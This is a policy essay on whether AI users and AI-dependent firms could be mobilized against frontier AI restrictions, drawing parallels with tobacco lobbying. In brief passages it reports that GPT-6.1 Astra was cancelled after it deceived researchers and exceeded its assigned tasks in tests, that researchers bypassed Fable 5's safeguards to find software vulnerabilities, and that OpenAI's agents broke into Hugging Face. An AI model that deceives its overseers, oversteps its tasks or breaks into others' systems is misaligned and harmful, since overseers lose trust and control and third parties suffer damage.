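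In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. If each account belonged to a different person, about seven in every million weekly ChatGPT users posted. Many of those users had never chosen GPT-4o, and others may have complained elsewhere, so the share of affected users who protested was higher. But the core of the movement was small and spread across 38 languages, so few legislators would have found many of their own constituents in it.

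The posts reached a higher peak in February 2026, when OpenAI permanently retired the model after about two weeks' notice, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. The number of complaints therefore cannot explain the different outcomes. In August OpenAI could restore the model as an option without disrupting its plans much, and it later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work. By February it could say that it had given them that time.

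The protesters' demands also differed from those an AI company would want them to make of a legislator. Among posts that made an explicit demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 12% asked for things like proper notice and adequate replacements. These would be new obligations on the company. However, 21% objected to changes in the model's behaviour, including the practice of switching sensitive conversations to a different model for safety. These people might join a campaign against certain safety rules. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has not finished testing its accuracy, so the percentages are approximate.

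OpenAI would also have found its most committed users awkward allies, because it worried that some users were too attached. It had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and one of its employees wrote of the old model, "I hope it dies soon". Philip Morris, by contrast, had worried that empowered smokers would quit.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

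The loss of Claude Fable 5 is closer to the effect of a law, because it began with a government order. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government applied export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

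Anthropic complied but objected in public. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes it as saying that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But users had had the model for only three days. One subscriber, writing on geekorthodox in *Fable 5 Access Suspended*, had signed up the day before, partly to try it, and wondered whether the suspension was "more of government's eternal idiocy". The head of a community of more than 17,000 engineers, writing on Collabnix (2026), told readers that most of them had lost access because they lived outside the United States. He added that every other Claude model was working normally and suggested what to do in the meantime. The law firm Steptoe concluded that businesses should not let critical work depend on one model.

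These reactions are only anecdotes, but most were about coping with the loss of access. Nobody seems to have counted the complaints or organized them into a campaign. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Its account of the negotiations doesn't suggest that user pressure played a part. Users got the model back on 1 July, but the new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

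Anthropic's announcement thanked users for "bearing with us through this disruption" and did not ask them to contact anyone, so the disruption did not test what users would do if a developer asked them to act. A company that needs officials' approval to restore its product has good reason to avoid flooding those officials with calls.

Users may hardly notice the loss of a model they never had, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*, relays a report that the company cancelled it after the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in tests. It was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so some users lost a useful product, but they could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that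 month. Users who read that the model had lied to its makers may also have been glad not to get it. They might react differently to a law that stopped a model nobody had found fault with.

### Uber, TikTok and Coinbase

Other digital companies have asked their customers to lobby. In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, supported a limit on the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders the long waits or lack of cars it said the limit would cause, and invited them to email the city government. Within days the city dropped the limit and agreed to study traffic instead. Uber was also running television advertisements and lobbying council members, so riders' emails were not the only pressure on the city. In 2018 the council limited new licences.

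When London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, more than 800,000 people signed a petition supporting the company, but the authority did not back down. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and a court gave it a short licence in June 2018, after it had changed some of the practices the authority had criticized. Fable 5 also came back because its company fixed at least part of what the regulator had complained about.

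TikTok's campaign failed much faster. On 7 March 2024 it showed American users a notice urging them to call their representatives about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The company claimed 170 million American users, and the calls overwhelmed some congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 six days later. Some members said the calls, many from teenagers, had confirmed their fear that the app could be used to influence Americans, and they took this as a reason to pass the bill.

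The bill became law in April, and TikTok went offline for less than a day in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement until a mostly American group took over the US business. He had credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, so its users may have mattered more as a politician's audience than as callers to Congress.

Coinbase built a more permanent group, Stand With Crypto, which claimed more than a million supporters before the 2024 election. It graded candidates from A to F, set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called Congress, and made at least four visits to the Capitol, according to Transformer. Journalists who doubted that many people voted on crypto also reported the group's numbers. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency. But Coinbase was also a large donor to Fairshake,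 a super PAC that, with its affiliates, made crypto the biggest industry spender in the 2024 general election. Legislators therefore had reason to fear the industry's spending even if they doubted that many people voted on crypto.

The crypto campaign also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because many of its supporters owned crypto and could hope that friendlier laws would raise its price. Using a chatbot doesn't give people an asset that gains value when Congress rejects a restriction. AI companies do have access to the campaign's experience through OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who often gets credit for designing crypto's political strategy.

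The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen offer a way to explain these different results. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), they argue that large platforms have political power because consumers depend on them and politicians hesitate to disrupt services that so many people use. Platforms have this power even if consumers don't organize. But consumers are also citizens, and a platform becomes vulnerable when an issue makes them think about privacy or security instead of convenience. In New York, Uber kept the debate focused on how long riders would wait for a car. Congress discussed TikTok as a matter of national security, so the app's popularity made it look more dangerous.

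Heavy AI users expect both benefits and harms from AI. In the Annenberg surveys, 72% of them expected it to have a positive effect on medical research and 44% on education, but 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and 57% on jobs. They were exactly as pessimistic about privacy as the public as a whole. In a debate about restrictions, a company would try to keep the focus on medical research and education, while its opponents would prefer to discuss privacy and jobs.

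### Why AI users might be easier to mobilize than smokers

AI users have a less embarrassing product to defend than smokers did. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters or write software can describe a clear benefit to a legislator. AI users could present themselves as workers or students who want to keep a useful tool, without having to claim to be victims.

AI users also do not visibly harm the people beside them, as smokers do. This difference could shrink, because people who blame AI for lost jobs or data centres may extend the blame to those who use it. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Some of the GPT-4o users already felt judged. Of their posts that made a demand, 13% asked people to stop portraying them as addicted or deluded, or complained of similar treatment.

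AI companies' strongest advantage is that they can reach supporters through the product itself. Reynolds and Build American AI had to pay to reach theirs, whereas a chatbot company can show a notice to all its users in an afternoon. The United States has about 90 million heavy users, or about 200,000 per House district. If one in a thousand called their representative, each member would receive about 200 calls. No single company serves all these users, but one with a quarter of them could still generate about 50 calls per member.

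The chatbot could also write the user's letter, but legislators would soon realize how little effort these letters took. They would still give some weight to a phone call or a visit because it takes time.

### Why they might be harder to mobilize

Smoking bans took away something smokers did every day, whereas a restriction on frontier AI might only prevent the release of a model that nobody outside its developer has used. Even subscribers may not know which capabilities they have missed. The GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests that few people will campaign for the release of such a model.

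AI users also have closer substitutes than smokers did. A restaurant smoking ban covered every cigarette, so smokers could not get around it by switching brands. Fable 5's users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to a competitor's model, and for many tasks the difference would have been small. The GPT-4o protest is the main evidence against this argument. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent, even though OpenAI considered its successor better. People who have spent more than a year getting used to a model may not accept a substitute that performs better in tests. But these users seem to be a small minority, and they were attached to an old model, whereas most proposals to restrict frontier AI concern the newest ones.

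Many AI users favour regulation, which would weaken any group's claim to speak for all of them. This does not make them harder to organize than smokers, because a sponsor needs only the minority that agrees with it. AI companies would have trouble if the majority spoke up too. Few smokers joined groups that supported smoking bans, but a union whose members use AI every day can campaign for stricter rules and say it also speaks for users.

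AI users don't seem to think of themselves as a group. The people who came closest called themselves defenders of GPT-4o, not of AI, and they were opposing OpenAI, the company that made it. Coinbase could appeal to crypto owners who already followed the same news and prices. A nurse who asks a chatbot about her rota and a programmer who runs several AI agents have much less in common.

### Two imagined laws

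If Congress paused the training of models larger than those already in use, every chatbot would work the same on the day the law took effect as it had the day before. A company could still send its users a notice, but it could not show them what they would lose, as Uber did with its map of missing cars, because nobody knows exactly what the larger models would have done. The daily usefulness of existing chatbots would not help the company much either, since the law would not affect them.

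The company would have to describe future benefits, and medicine would probably be its best subject, because patients waiting for a treatment would be more persuasive witnesses than subscribers who wanted a better assistant. But patients' groups are third-party allies with their own priorities, and some might ask why existing models were not enough.

Public opinion would initially favor the law. The AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop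 AI faster than China. A short pause that China joined would fit these opinions, but a long one that applied only to American companies would not.

Support for a pause might fall over time because the losses could become easier to see, whereas Irish smokers' support for the smoking ban rose. If a foreign company released a much better model that Americans could not use, or could use only by sending their data abroad, users would have a specific complaint.

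A law that withdrew a model already in use would be much easier to campaign against, because users would feel the loss at once. The company could show the model greyed out in the menu, name the law responsible and add a button for calling a legislator. Users' reactions would still depend on how long they had used the model and which others were still available. There were scattered complaints when Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days, and a small movement formed when GPT-4o was withdrawn after 15 months. If the law removed every model above some level of capability, switching to a competitor would not help, and people who had built their working day around such models would have the strongest reason to protest.

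Legislators could reduce the opposition by giving users several months' notice and leaving somewhat weaker models available. Some of the GPT-4o protesters asked for arrangements like these. The developer would also influence how much disruption users felt. Anthropic had a practical reason to shut off Fable 5 for everyone, but a company that wanted a public outcry could apply an order as broadly and abruptly as possible.

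Users' reactions could depend as much on the reason for the withdrawal as on the loss of access. If officials withdrew a model because of a disputed test result, users would probably see an arbitrary interruption of their work. If they withdrew it after it had helped someone attack a hospital, many of the same users would think of their own safety first, and a notice asking them to defend the model could go as badly as TikTok's did.

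## Evidence on developers and businesses that depend on AI

A business that writes to a legislator can point to lost sales and jobs, while a chatbot user can usually describe only an inconvenience. Tobacco shops had the same advantage over smokers, and Italian tobacconists used it when they sent a flood of responses to the European Commission's 2010 consultation. Restaurants sold food, so the cigarette companies first had to convince them that a smoking ban would drive customers away. Firms that rely on AI could resemble the shops or the restaurants, depending on how much a restriction would cost them.

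### How much firms depend on AI

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 22% of firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, up from 27% a year before. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit.

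A company that can't see an effect of AI on its profits has little evidence to show a legislator. Some firms may be saving time without recording it, and profits may follow later, but most would struggle today to say how much money they would lose without AI.

Many developers and businesses also don't need the most capable models. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and several other models on 11 December 2026. Suppose a firm uses GPT-5 mini to sort customers' letters, and each month it sends the model a billion tokens (short pieces of text) and receives 200 million. At the prices in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), it pays $650 a month. OpenAI's recommended replacement would raise the bill to $2,000, while a cheaper new model would cut it to $200 if it sorted the letters well enough. This firm cares about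 price and reliability, so a pause in training larger models would hardly affect it.

### Shops, growers and restaurants

| Group | What a restriction on frontier AI could cost it | Closest tobacco counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms built on a laboratory's model | Future improvements, or current sales if a law withdraws the model | Tobacco shops |
| Developers of open-weight models | The right to release their own product | Small cigarette makers |
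| Suppliers of chips, power and construction | Orders for new data centres | Tobacco growers |
| Ordinary firms that use AI | Some savings and convenience | Restaurants |

A company that charges programmers for AI coding help earns more when they use more of it, just as a tobacconist earns more when people smoke more. But a pause in training would be more like a ban on new cigarette brands, because the company could keep selling help from existing models, as the tobacconist could keep selling existing brands. Software firms would lose sales the way a tobacconist does when people smoke less only if a law withdrew models that their customers already used.

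Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are more exposed. They can't recall downloaded copies, so a rule requiring them to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could amount to a ban on releasing it.

Chip makers would lose orders if laboratories trained fewer large models, though laboratories also need chips to run existing models. Power companies and builders can find other customers more easily than a tobacco farmer can. They also have less reliable local support than tobacco growers did, since most towns that voted on data centres in November 2026 opposed the data centres.

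### Start-ups against SB 1047

In 2024 AI startups joined a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to follow safety plans and be able to shut down models under their control. It would also have allowed the state attorney general to sue them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

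Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter against the bill, and more than 100 of its start-ups signed it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI also campaigned against the bill. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that only someone who deliberately lied to the state would risk a perjury charge, and legislators later removed the perjury provision.

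Hardly any start-up spends $100 million training a model, so almost none would have had to comply. They still had an indirect reason to object, because many built products on Meta's open-weight models, and Meta might have stopped releasing its largest ones if the state could sue it over how other people used them. In the 1990s, the Massachusetts convenience stores similarly feared that cigarette makers would leave the state to protect their recipes. In both cases, whether the smaller firms lost anything depended on what larger companies decided, and those companies were fighting the law themselves.

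Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated large models even when people used them for harmless purposes, while leaving out smaller models that could be just as dangerous. He also warned against holding back innovation. The start-ups may have influenced him, but several of California's members of Congress had also opposed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

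### Two letters about open models

The next big mobilization was over Chinese models. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and American officials discussed restricting access to such models. The Little Tech Association, a new trade group with about 200 member companies, wrote to President Trump asking for targeted safeguards instead. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* quotes Politico calling this the first time Silicon Valley's start-ups had organized to take a position on one of the administration's core AI policies.

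The companies had a practical reason to act. The Next Web explains that Chinese open models are cheap and free to build on, and that founders short of money rely on them. But the letter may have had little to prevent, since Politico's anonymous sources said senior officials had not seriously considered an outright ban.

A second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), drew much wider support. It was dated 24 July, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it. The signatories include chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, dozens of software start-ups, and companies in other lines of business, such as DoorDash, Spotify, Comcast and Siemens. By comparison, the R.J. Reynolds coalition Get Government Off Our Back had listed 39 organizations.

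Signing a letter takes little effort, but these signatories had a clearer stake than the home-schoolers on the Reynolds list. Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that they all had business reasons to oppose a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told her that Replit could use Kimi K3 to put pressure on the prices it pays. OpenAI also signed, possibly because it did not want officials deciding which models companies may offer.

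The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Part of its argument was directed at the leading laboratories. It warned that customers could become "locked into a single provider" and objected to "paying frontier-model prices for every task". It did not defend the freedom to train ever larger closed models. The signatories showed that firms will act within days to protect a cheap supply of AI, which is more than AI users have done. But protecting their own supply is different from helping a laboratory oppose a limit on its training.

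Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but doubted that open models necessarily make safeguards easier or help defenders more than attackers.

### Who pays for "little tech"

Andreessen Horowitz popularized the phrase "little tech" in 2024 by publishing a political agenda for start-ups. It and Y Combinator also backed the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups on AI rules. In June 2026 the network sponsored a discussion in New York. Axios (2026) reported that guests there warned that flawed regulation could hand the industry to its dominant companies. The network and both of its backers signed the open-weights letter.

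This money looks different from Philip Morris's payments to restaurants, because Philip Morris owned no share of the restaurants it recruited. Both investors own parts of start-ups and lose money when those companies fail, so they can fairly say they share the start-ups' interests. But Andreessen Horowitz also has a stake in OpenAI and is a main donor to Leading the Future, so the word "little" fits some of its companies better than the firm itself. A legislator who hears from the network, the super PAC and the investors may be hearing from the same people three times, as New York legislators did when one small tavern group used several names.

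The Little Tech Association is harder to classify. Its members include Y Combinator and the email company Proton, but the news reports on its letter did not identify its main funders.

An earlier small-business group came closer to the tobacco model. Politico reported in 2022 that Google and Amazon funded the Connected Commerce Council, which opposed stricter antitrust laws in the name of small firms. Some of the businesses it listed as members told the reporter they had never heard of it. The technology industry had tried this method before laws on frontier AI became a major issue.

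Some start-ups dislike regulation without anyone organizing them. At an October 2026 event in San Francisco, founders and investors said that the government's hands-off policy would bring higher profits to companies selling AI for defence and security, according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz organized the event as part of a series, so the audience was not a random sample of founders.

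### Forecasts of closures and costs

Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the Little Tech Association, predicted that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would make "hundreds of companies" shut down immediately, but he published no method or list of companies. A company that had already downloaded a model would not have to stop using it at once unless the law also banned its use. Companies that rent Chinese models from a hosting service would be at greater risk.

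A better-known forecast came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which estimated in 2021 that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The centre belongs to a foundation that large technology companies help to fund, though this doesn't prove that any of them ordered the study.

The centre took its cost figures from a study prepared for the European Commission. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on that study, objected to how the centre used the figures. They had calculated that compliance could raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to 17% if its developer did not already have suitable controls. They expected only a small share of AI systems to count as high-risk, so the 17% could not apply to AI investment in general.

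Suppose companies invest €100 billion in AI and a tenth of it goes into high-risk systems. If every developer of those systems faced the full 17%, the cost would be €1.7 billion. Applying 17% to all the investment gives €17 billion. The Tobacco Institute generalized in a similar way from its 30% figure for Beverly Hills.

The forecast's five years are over, but the high-risk rules it was based on have yet to take effect, so the current level of European investment cannot show whether the forecast was right. The predicted effects of SB 1047 are even less testable because Newsom vetoed the bill.

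OpenAI's December shutdown could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare software firms that relied heavily on the retired models with similar firms that used other suppliers, and follow their sales, costs and closures for a year. If the first group does no worse, firms can probably cope with losing a model when they have time and a substitute. The comparison would provide much weaker evidence about the effects of a law that removed every model above some level of capability.

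### When laboratories ask for limits

Philip Morris wanted restaurants to help it resist smoking bans. By contrast, several leading AI laboratories were asking for limits on themselves by late 2026, and many of the objections came from smaller companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. In November Amodei proposed a law with mandatory audits and a 60- to 90-day wait before a laboratory could use a new model to develop the next. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

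Smaller developers feared that a slowdown would leave them permanently behind. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of a few laboratories.

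Whether they are right depends on how the restriction is designed. If Congress stopped everyone's training for a year, Bellamy's institute would still be six months behind at the end. If Congress only barred models more capable than the best existing one, the institute could catch up in about six months at its present speed, while the leaders waited. Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to the second design. Smaller developers could therefore favour some restrictions on frontier AI, as long as these limited capability and the developers could afford to comply.

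Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks's objection that the audits Amodei wants are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a laboratory earning $20 billion and 20% for a start-up earning $100 million. Legislators could exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did. Safety advocates answer that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

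Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the laboratories' promises of a slower pace worried some of the start-ups that buy from them. In September, four consumers filed a federal lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they said would delay improvements to their paid subscriptions. These customers want better models soon, but they are complaining about the laboratories, so anyone organizing them against a restriction would need a different sponsor, such as an investor, a chip maker or a developer that opposed the slowdown.

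### Cursor and OpenAI

A software firm can also lose access to a model when no law requires it. Cursor, a popular coding tool, offered models from several laboratories. Its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in a year. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply it with any future models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that Musk's businesses had broken OpenAI's terms before, so the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to them. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes the reply of Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, that his company had trusted OpenAI to be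 "neutral infrastructure".

Truell also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. If revenue were proportional to traffic, that share would be worth about $200 million a year, which is a large sum, but Cursor could survive losing it. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts or through a cloud company. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor.

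OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and extended access to the GPT-6 family. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. TechCrunch, relayed by Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, but nobody has confirmed this.

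The two companies settled the dispute as commercial partners, and a start-up with a single supplier and little revenue would have had much less bargaining power. Other firms have already lost access. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's use of Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic cut off OpenAI two months later. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems.

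A firm that builds on an AI laboratory's model has to consider that the laboratory may launch a similar product, raise its prices or end the contract, whereas restaurant owners had no reason to think that Philip Morris would open a rival restaurant. If firms that depend on AI organized, they might ask legislators for guaranteed access on fair terms, which the laboratories would probably resist.

### Liability and security

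Businesses may also want stricter rules for the models they use. Fear of lawsuits led the California Restaurant Association to support a smoking ban. A company could likewise be sued if its AI agent deleted a customer's records or broke into another firm's systems, even though the company did not make the model. It would have reason to welcome independent tests that caught such faults before the model went on sale, particularly if the laboratory that made the model paid for them.

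Even a company that has suffered a serious attack by AI agents may oppose some restrictions on AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, in July 2026, yet the company signed a letter that month against restricting open models. The letter argued that defenders need access to systems as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face also had a commercial reason to sign, because its business depends on open models. It could still support a rule requiring laboratories to contain their agents more securely.
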